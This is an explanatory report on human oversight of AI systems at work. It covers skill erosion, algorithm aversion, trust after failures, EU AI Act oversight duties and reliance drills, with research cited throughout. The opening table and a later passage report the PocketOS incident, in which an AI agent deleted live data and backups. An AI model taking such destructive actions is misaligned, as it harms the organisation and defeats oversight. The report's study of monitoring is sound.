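| **PocketOS** | Agent able to delete live data and backups | The company, when its database vanished | 30-hour outage | Months of data lost or rebuilt by hand |

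Staff at the bank and officials in the Robodebt departments knew about the problems long before their organisations acted, so better detection would have helped little in either case. A union and a tribunal hearing forced the bank to act within weeks. The checks on Robodebt failed for years, partly because officials misled the people responsible for them.

### Whether staff can still do the work unaided

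Falling back to manual work is possible only if people still know how to do it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether they would. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Designers also expect the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

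Automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over when it fails. Physical skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy when they have to act. Mental skills suffer too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn which strategies work only by trying them and seeing the results. Taking over also demands more skill than normal operation, because the operator has to step in when something unusual has happened.

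Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first operators of an automated plant had learned the work by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her argument is compatible with some skills fading more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Caseworkers in the benefits office could probably still add up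 payslips but might struggle to notice that one was missing.

There is less evidence from office work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that had long used software to manage the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. When the firm stopped using it, staff had lost much of the understanding they needed to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed this while the software was running. One case is not enough to establish how common this is, but it suggests that asking staff whether they could cope without a system is a poor test.

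### The 2025 colonoscopy study

The best-known recent evidence on AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

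| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. If the doctors did become worse at finding growths, some patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

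The study was observational, however, so something else that changed between the two periods could have lowered detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so fatigue or shorter examinations might explain the fall. He also found it surprising that such experienced doctors would lose their skill within three months. The patients may have differed too, in ways that adjusting for age and sex would not capture.

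The results with AI add to the doubt. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection rates, yet the rate with AI in the later period was about three percentage points below the rate without it in the earlier period. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become worse at finding growths even with AI's help, or something unrelated to AI had made growths rarer or harder to find.

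A change of habit seems more plausible than a rapid loss of ability. Doctors who are used to the system highlighting growths may search the screen less actively when it is off. They might regain the habit of searching after a few unaided sessions, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI, keep their workloads equal and then compare them unaided on similar patients. The Polish result gives clinics good reason to monitor how well their doctors detect growths without AI, but until such evidence exists, it is a weak basis for predicting how much skill those doctors will lose.

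### What a fallback plan needs

A fallback plan starts with how many staff the office would need without the system. If a caseworker has seven hours a day for files and needs 21 minutes per file with the system but 42 without it, output falls from 20 files a day to 10. An office that normally keeps up would fall behind by half its intake each day. The plan should therefore list the people the office can borrow and which cases come first, for example applicants with no other income.

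Those people need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or using simulators where that is impractical. She also warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen. At the speeds above, deciding five files a week unaided takes a caseworker an extra 105 minutes. If someone checks those decisions, the office can find out whether its staff can still do the work. New caseworkers need more practice because they have no earlier skill to maintain. Switching the system off for an occasional half-day also shows whether the whole office can cope, including people who answer the telephone or approve payments.

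Staff can work by hand only if they can reach the records. Payslips and past decisions should be available outside the AI system in a form people can read, and backups should not depend on the same supplier account or storage as the live data. Organisations should occasionally restore a file from backup, since an untested backup may not work.

The plan also needs a trigger, so that nobody has to argue about whether to switch to manual work. Suppose the office audits 50 files a week and normally finds errors in 0.85% of them. A rule to switch after three errors in one audit would cause a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate jumped to 10%, there would be an 89% chance of triggering the switch in the first week. At 5% the chance would be only 46%, so the office would also need to look at results over several weeks. Some events should trigger the switch on their own, such as the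 system sending a refusal letter without a caseworker's approval.

A named person on each shift should have the authority to switch away from the AI system without asking the manager responsible for the office's output, but should not be able to switch back alone. The office can wait to return to the system until someone has tested the repair on the files that failed and staff have cleared enough of the backlog for caseworkers to check the first new recommendations properly.

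## How trust and effort change after a failure

When a benefits office restarts its repaired system, some caseworkers may redo every calculation by hand, while others may go back to signing files without reading them. Experiments have produced both reactions. Much depends on whether people find out that the system was wrong and what kind of choice they have about using it.

### The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion

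In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates. One group made 15 predictions and, after each one, saw how far off they and the model had been. Other groups saw only their own results, only the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's predictions for ten more students.

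The model predicted more accurately than people in all five studies. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business school task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task about air travel from US states. But in all four studies that tested the effect of watching the model make predictions, people who had watched it were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's results and human results, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

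People lost confidence in the model more readily than in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. They ended up about equally confident in the model and themselves, and most people in that position bet on the human.

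Some of the confidence people lost had been unrealistic. In the largest study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6.

These studies also gave participants an all-or-nothing choice. A caseworker can accept some recommendations and override others, so a modest loss of confidence need not lead them to abandon the system.

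### Bidding to use an AI tool that has made errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool trying to draw ten diagrams from a fictional user's instructions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, which gave a finer measure than a yes-or-no choice. They wrote the new instructions themselves and earned $0.50 each time the tool drew the right diagram.

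For each diagram, a computer drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid the drawn price rather than their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance to use the tool is worth to them, because they may overpay if they bid more and may miss a good price if they bid less. Someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time and does not mind risk should therefore bid $0.25.

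| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

The average bid fell by only 6 cents between one error and five. If people had simply expected the success rate they had seen, it would have fallen by 20 cents, from $0.45 to $0.25. People may have bid low after one error because they disliked the risk or doubted their own instructions, so the low bids do not prove that they overreacted to the error. No group saw a tool without errors, so the effect of the first error on bids is unknown.

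Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. The bidding experiment did show this pattern among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI: those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this while exploring the data, so it needs a separate test.

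Participants also rated how useful they expected AI to be, before and after the tasks. These ratings gave a different impression from the bids, with a statistically significant difference between easy and hard errors. But participants risked no money on a rating, and one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 4. Bids are in the same unit for everyone, and participants lose money if they bid too high or too low, so a bid comes closer to measuring reliance than trust.

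Bids have limits too. Participants bid before seeing the tool's output, so their bids cannot show whether they would have accepted a wrong diagram. Employees also rarely pay for their tools, but an organisation can get similar information by recording how often staff use a system when they are free not to.

### When people keep following a system that is wrong

People may keep relying on an AI system even after they stop rating it as reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered science and reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for in each conversation. The model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the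 model always disagreed with the student.

In the fifth conversation, 95% of students switched to the model's answer if it had been right in the previous four, and 61% still did so if it had been wrong in all four. The students had felt unsure about the final question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students did recognise the poor record, rating the reliability of the model that had been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for the model that had always been right.

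In a second experiment, the students did not see the correct answers, and the model's record made no reliable difference to how persuasive it was. They followed a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), whereas the 2015 studies found the opposite preference.

The students had little to lose, and most workplace systems are not instructed to argue for wrong answers. But a system that fails without any visible sign can also give fluent reasons for its answer, and few offices tell caseworkers how their cases turned out. Algorithm aversion therefore offers little protection against errors that nobody discovers.

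Studies also use "algorithm aversion" to mean different things. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and people rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This is evidence of under-reliance, but the measure counts any rejection of correct advice, whether or not the person had seen the AI fail.

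### How severity and timing affect trust

*UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes a University at Buffalo scenario study of more than 300 working adults. People tended to forgive small errors, especially when the researchers had described the AI as highly competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply regardless of the description. The researchers advised employers not to oversell AI, because trust is hard to rebuild once employees feel misled.

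A sharp reaction to a severe error can be reasonable even if the system is no less accurate than before, because more harmful errors justify more checking. A caseworker may not realise how much harm a misread payslip can do until one leaves a family without money for a month.

The timing of an error also affects how people rate a system. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine working in military security or social media moderation. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images. Some saw no errors, while the others saw one, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous.

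Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. When the error was in the last image, trust was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Clear differences appeared only in the military scenario.

People who saw the error at the end had no later successes to reassure them. Trust may therefore be at its lowest in a survey taken the day after an incident, so managers should repeat the survey some weeks later before drawing conclusions. A supplier could also inflate its ratings by ending a demonstration with easy cases.

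### How distrust spreads to other systems

One failure can make people doubt systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on government use of AI, including to allocate benefits. People generalised more broadly from an AI's failure than from a human's. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, and attribute it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

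Whether distrust should spread from one system to another depends on what they have in common. Two tools that use the same software to read scans may share a fault, so caseworkers should be cautious about both. If the eligibility system misreads a payslip, they have no such reason to doubt the office's translation tool. When managers announce a fault, they should say which other tools use the faulty part and which do not.

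People can also blame the wrong system when several contribute to one result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports an experiment in which 26 people played a naval battle game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. They made a series of decisions in each game before learning the result. After a poor result, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss.

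This was a small study of a game, but offices face a similar problem if one AI system reads payslips and another applies the benefit rules. A caseworker who sees only the wrongful refusal may start to doubt the rules system while still trusting the one that misread the income. Showing caseworkers the income read from the payslips before the recommendation would make the source of the error easier to find.

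### When a second system corrects the error

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of the idea that a visible correction reassures people. In the study, 157 people planned a course timetable with a human adviser. In some groups, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI assistant then caught the mistake, either because the adviser asked it to check or because it monitored the conversation automatically. In other groups, the adviser worked without AI. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

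Errors made people trust the adviser less and made them less willing to use it again, even though the errors had been corrected. Trust in the AI assistant did not rise when it caught a mistake. Trust in the adviser seemed to fall less with automatic monitoring than without AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment did not test what happens when one AI system corrects another. If its result applies there too, staff will trust the corrected system less without trusting the correcting system more. The study also suggests why caseworkers might resent software that corrects them in front of an applicant. Showing corrections only to the caseworker would avoid the embarrassment, but the office should still record them.

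### How strong the aversion is overall

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI, combined 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, with an effect of −0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If one person who had judged an AI and one who had judged the alternative were picked at random, the AI would have the lower rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

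The aversion was weaker in business and management than in areas such as transport and public safety. It was also weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. These trends suggest that an office should not assume its staff are hostile to AI.

Consumer results may not apply to employees. Consumers can usually choose another product, while an employee may have to use the system to meet a quota. Employees also see the same system's output hundreds of times, may have to answer for its mistakes, and may have their jobs at stake. In the 2015 experiments, people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own, although this comparison was between separate studies. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. Some of these differences would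 make employees more averse than consumers and others less, so an organisation has to measure its own staff's behaviour.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the methods reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with a reduction of 0.55. Promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

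The two averages, 0.21 and 0.23, come from different people and tasks, so they may not cancel out. More importantly, reducing aversion does not make a system more accurate. If the eligibility system is wrong in a tenth of files, telling caseworkers that their colleagues like it could lead them to accept more of its errors as well as more of its correct answers.

### What a shortfall costs the employee

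In three studies, Yu and colleagues examined how the same employee's responses vary when AI performs worse than they expected. The shortfalls prompted adaptive responses, which improved employees' performance, and maladaptive ones, which harmed their well-being. The responses depended on employees' beliefs about their future opportunities.

After a failure, the same caseworker might respond both adaptively, by working out which kinds of file the system misreads, and maladaptively, by worrying about errors they may have missed. A manager who tracked only the number of correct files might see an improvement while the caseworker became exhausted. Managers should ask about strain as well as output, particularly if staff are spending extra time on checking. However, the rise in scrutiny after a visible failure may be brief.

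Future opportunities plausibly affect how people respond when AI falls short. Someone who expects learning to work with AI to lead to a better job may treat the shortfall as a problem worth solving, while someone who expects to lose their job may see only more unpaid effort. Managers can at least be clear about what the system means for people's jobs. The results from Yu and colleagues, published as a conference abstract, are a reason to watch for both responses, but they don't show how large either effect is.

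The studies draw on expectancy violations theory, in which people react to the gap between what they expected and what they got. The same error rate could therefore disappoint a caseworker who had heard that the system was nearly perfect, but not one who had seen the audit results. Publishing those results before launch may reduce early enthusiasm, but it gives staff a realistic standard for judging the first mistake.

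### Apologies, explanations and promises

Much of the research on repairing trust comes from experiments with robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which an explanation combined with an apology was among the most effective responses to a failure. When a robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had not responded.

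Apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as failures accumulate, according to a summary in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). In an experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), none of the verbal strategies brought trust back to its original level, though the robot kept making mistakes, which may have left too little time for trust to recover. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories of computer use, reports that an apology and an explanation can be enough after a minor failure, but that people need real compensation and commitments with clear dates after a severe one.

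In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a research citation or made a sexist career suggestion. Participants compared three kinds of apology in pairs: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the cause, and one that acknowledged the effect on the user. They generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the acknowledgement of harm after the sexist suggestion and had no clear preference after the invented citation.

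Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the invented citation or the sexist suggestion. However, they were judging a fictional user's conversation, and the chatbot always corrected its mistake. The study therefore shows which apology people like, but not whether an apology changes how carefully they check the next answer.

The explanation that best restores trust may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which blaming outside factors worked best, while *WSM-Aware HRI* cites others in which accepting the blame worked better than denying it. An organisation should still give the real cause, because staff need it to decide what to check. Staff who are told "The system misreads some scanned payslips" know which files to look at, which they couldn't learn from "AI can make mistakes". Someone who is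 responsible for the system and can commit to a repair date should give the explanation.

### Demonstrated fixes and control over the output

Seeing a system work correctly can restore trust, sometimes on very little evidence. One participant in the study by Freel and colleagues thought the classifier was bad when it got the first image wrong, then decided it was "surprisingly really good" after it got the rest right. But a run of 13 correct answers is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 21%. In the military scenario, trust was harder to restore if the first error was severe.

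A demonstration is more convincing if it uses the cases that failed before and enough new ones to detect a remaining fault. The test on 352 scanned payslips, suggested earlier for restarting the system, would also work as this demonstration. Caseworkers could help choose the payslips, which would take some of their time but make it harder for the supplier to select easy cases.

Giving people some control over a model's output makes them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its predictions unchanged or not at all, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule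 10 of the 20 predictions.

People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by less than 5 on average. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of people who could not adjust the predictions, mainly because more of them used the model. In a later study in the same paper, being able to adjust the predictions also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made errors. People who could make only limited changes performed better over time than those who could change the predictions as much as they liked.

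This remedy suits a system that is usually more accurate than its users and makes only small errors. It would be dangerous in the benefits office, where a caseworker allowed to adjust incomes by 10% could not correct £7,240 to £1,240 but might still feel in control. The office could instead let caseworkers change any figure, but ask them to point to the payslip that supports a large change.

### Whether a fall in trust is justified

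Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 90% chance that the eligibility system is sound and gets 2% of files wrong, and a 10% chance that it has a fault and gets 20% wrong. The caseworker gets 6% wrong when working by hand. For simplicity, the caseworker can only accept the system's recommendations or work without it. The table uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability given new evidence.

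| What the caseworker has seen | Chance of a fault | Expected error rate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 10% | 3.8% | Accept |
| One wrong recommendation | 53% | 11.5% | Work by hand |
| The same error, then 20 right recommendations | 2% | 2.3% | Accept |

An error is ten times as likely from the faulty system as from the sound one, so a single error justifies a large fall in trust. A caseworker who still works by hand after the 20 correct recommendations is overreacting, and can expect to get 6% of files wrong instead of the 2.3% expected from following the system. But those 20 recommendations are evidence only if someone has checked them, and only for the same kind of file.

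The same error also justifies a stronger reaction to a newly installed system than to one with a long, audited record. If earlier audits had made the caseworker 99% sure that the system was sound, one error would raise the expected error rate only to about 3.7%, and accepting would still be the better choice.

In the 2015 experiments, people who had expected the model to be nearly perfect were right to lower their opinion of it, but wrong to bet on their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's.

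Managers should test restored trust in the same way, by comparing how often staff accept the system's output with the results of blind audits of the same kinds of file. Staff may trust the system again because of an apology, a small adjustment they can make or a few weeks without complaints, even though its error rate has not changed. If they start accepting more of its output before the audit results improve, they are probably over-relying on it again. If audit results have been good for months but caseworkers still redo every sum, managers should show them the results and ask what they have seen that the audits may have missed.

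## Testing whether human oversight catches failures

A blind audit shows how many errors got past the caseworkers in a benefits office, but only after the letters have gone out. The office can find out sooner by giving caseworkers known errors and counting how many they stop. It first needs to know what caseworkers require to stop errors, because they can let one through for reasons other than inattention.

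### What an overseer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person in the process does not by itself make oversight effective.

The person overseeing an AI system has to understand its output, have the time and information to judge it, and have the authority to change or stop it. Gaube and colleagues turn these needs into questions that an office can ask in order. Does the caseworker have the evidence, such as the payslips? Would they notice that a figure doesn't match, and realise what it means? Are they allowed to act, and is acting practical? A caseworker who spots the £7,240 error can't stop it if they need a signature from a supervisor who is on leave.

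*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that adds two personal conditions. Overseers must be fit to work, for example not exhausted, and they must want to do the job properly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act gives oversight duties to both the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The imaginary office pays in pounds, so the Act would not normally apply to it, but it would apply to a similar office in Dublin or Berlin.

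Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
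- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and organisations must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

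These duties do not apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to set new dates for them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
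| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer has received training", or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correctly override errors.

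A checklist takes little effort, but an office could pass it while its staff miss most errors. A test gives direct evidence but requires expertise, and its results may not carry over to another workplace or a new version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That may not be enough, because a clear result can also be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers nearly always did extra checks but still left most of the silent defects in place.

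### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents and argued that they expect oversight that most evidence suggests people cannot provide. He sorted the policies into three approaches and found a weakness in each.

Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around them by having someone sign every output. Others let staff override the algorithm, but people often override correct outputs and follow wrong ones. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" human input, which usually means staff understand the algorithm and think independently of it. But explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

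Green also argues that these policies can do harm by making a faulty system seem safe. If leaders can say that a person checks every output, they face less pressure to show that the system works, and they have someone to blame when it doesn't. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed a poor investigation and said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

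Green also sees a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is unnecessary if it may never change a decision, and if it may, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

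Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it, first in experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would review the evidence, and the agency would keep monitoring after the launch. Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse when they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy.

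Green's verdict on human ability is too pessimistic for some workplaces. He acknowledges that hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong risk scores, and two later trials in child protection found better outcomes when staff could see a score. The bail judges fit his argument, since most of them made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Because the results are mixed, a manager can't assume that oversight works in their own office, which is a good reason to accept Green's burden of proof.

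Testing human oversight can't settle every objection, though. Even if caseworkers caught every misread payslip, the office could still be applying an unlawful rule, as happened under Robodebt.

### Replies from oversight frameworks and design research

Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can become symbolic and that overseers can become scapegoats. Part of their answer is to replace reliance on one reviewer with at least three layers of oversight: people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many outputs and can change the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, a caseworker might correct one misread payslip while an analyst notices that the errors all come from scanned documents.

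One template for recording who oversees what has been applied to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding such gaps is useful before a launch, but a completed template doesn't show that anyone catches errors.

Faas and colleagues studied what the work is like for the overseer in workshops with 12 people who had experience marking student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old marking habits.

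Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand the AI better, contribute meaningfully and have contact with other people. Their designs included a separate area for borderline fails. They also included a button for changing a mark but none for accepting it, so that nobody felt obliged to judge every answer. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design to produce twelve considerations for oversight software.

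The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so the designs are still ideas to test. Some designs could backfire. Participants wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, which could leave its confident mistakes unchecked. Some participants also wanted a human-like AI colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. An office could run the same test with two versions of the screen and keep the one that helps staff catch more errors.

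### How a reliance drill works

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a five-step drill for testing people who oversee AI at work. The paper defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A fair drill therefore uses errors that staff could find with the evidence and time they normally have.

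1. Choose realistic errors. They should matter, but a quick skim should not reveal them. The benefits office could copy errors from its audits and reports, such as a misread income or a missing payslip. Someone can edit the output by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. Hunter and colleagues did the latter with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which then gave a wrong medical answer with a convincing explanation. Instructing the AI is quicker, but a person still has to confirm what is wrong with each output.

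2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work is more realistic, while a separate test setting is safer. The choice depends on whether the organisers are sure they can stop an error before it does harm. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control.

3. Run the drill with a guaranteed stop. In their example, doctors review AI-drafted emails to patients, and about one in a thousand contains a planted error. The software prevents any email from going out during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent. In the benefits office, the software should block the letter for a seeded file even if a caseworker signs it.

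4. Debrief staff and check for harm. The organisers confirm that they have removed every planted error, then explain what it was and how the person could have found it. They also look for side effects, such as stress.

5. Correct the problem. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning and moving to training if the person keeps missing errors. If many people miss them, the organisation should change the process or consider removing the AI.

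A realistic drill takes a long time because it plants errors only rarely. If ten caseworkers each handle 20 files a day, with one planted error per thousand files, the office would need 200 working days to collect 40 results. A test setting could produce the same number in a day or two, but staff would see errors far more often than usual and would probably be more alert.

Testing oversight of AI agents requires a different drill, because someone may have to act before there is a finished output to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents as they work. An organisation can test this supervision by giving an agent a faulty instruction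 in a copy of its systems and timing how long staff take to notice and stop the agent. If an agent can do its damage within seconds, as at PocketOS, watching it will not help, and the organisation has to rely on limits it set beforehand.

### Precedents and later evidence

Hunter and colleagues argued for reliance drills in their 2024 paper but did not test them. They outlined a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make people reject good advice.

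Later experiments have tested parts of the idea. In both *Looks Fine to Me* and the letter-search experiments, participants got better at detection after receiving feedback on planted errors or targets, though *Looks Fine to Me* had no comparison group without feedback. Neither study followed staff through a programme of drills in their own jobs.

Airports have used a similar method for decades. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they spotted the fake. The threat exists only on the screen, so a miss puts nobody in danger. A planted error in a benefits file is riskier because it could change a real decision.

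Hunter and colleagues compare drills to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails. In a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, published in 2022, Daniele Lain and colleagues found that the training shown to people who fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible. An office should therefore use a drill mainly to measure how well people catch failures, and run another after any training to find out whether it worked.

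### Objections to drills

Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious if they feel someone could trick them at any moment. Managers can reduce this anxiety by reporting results for whole teams and using individual results only for coaching. Punishing people for missing a planted error would give them another reason to hide real ones.

Drills also involve deception, but the office can tell staff and their representatives that drills take place, what kinds of error they contain and who sees the results, and withhold only the timing. Staff may then check more carefully all year. This is a good outcome in itself, but it makes the measured catch rate less typical of an office without drills.

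After a drill, some people may start rejecting correct output, and others may switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. The debrief should show staff the error they missed and tell them how often the system is right. The organisation should also keep measuring how often staff reject correct output.

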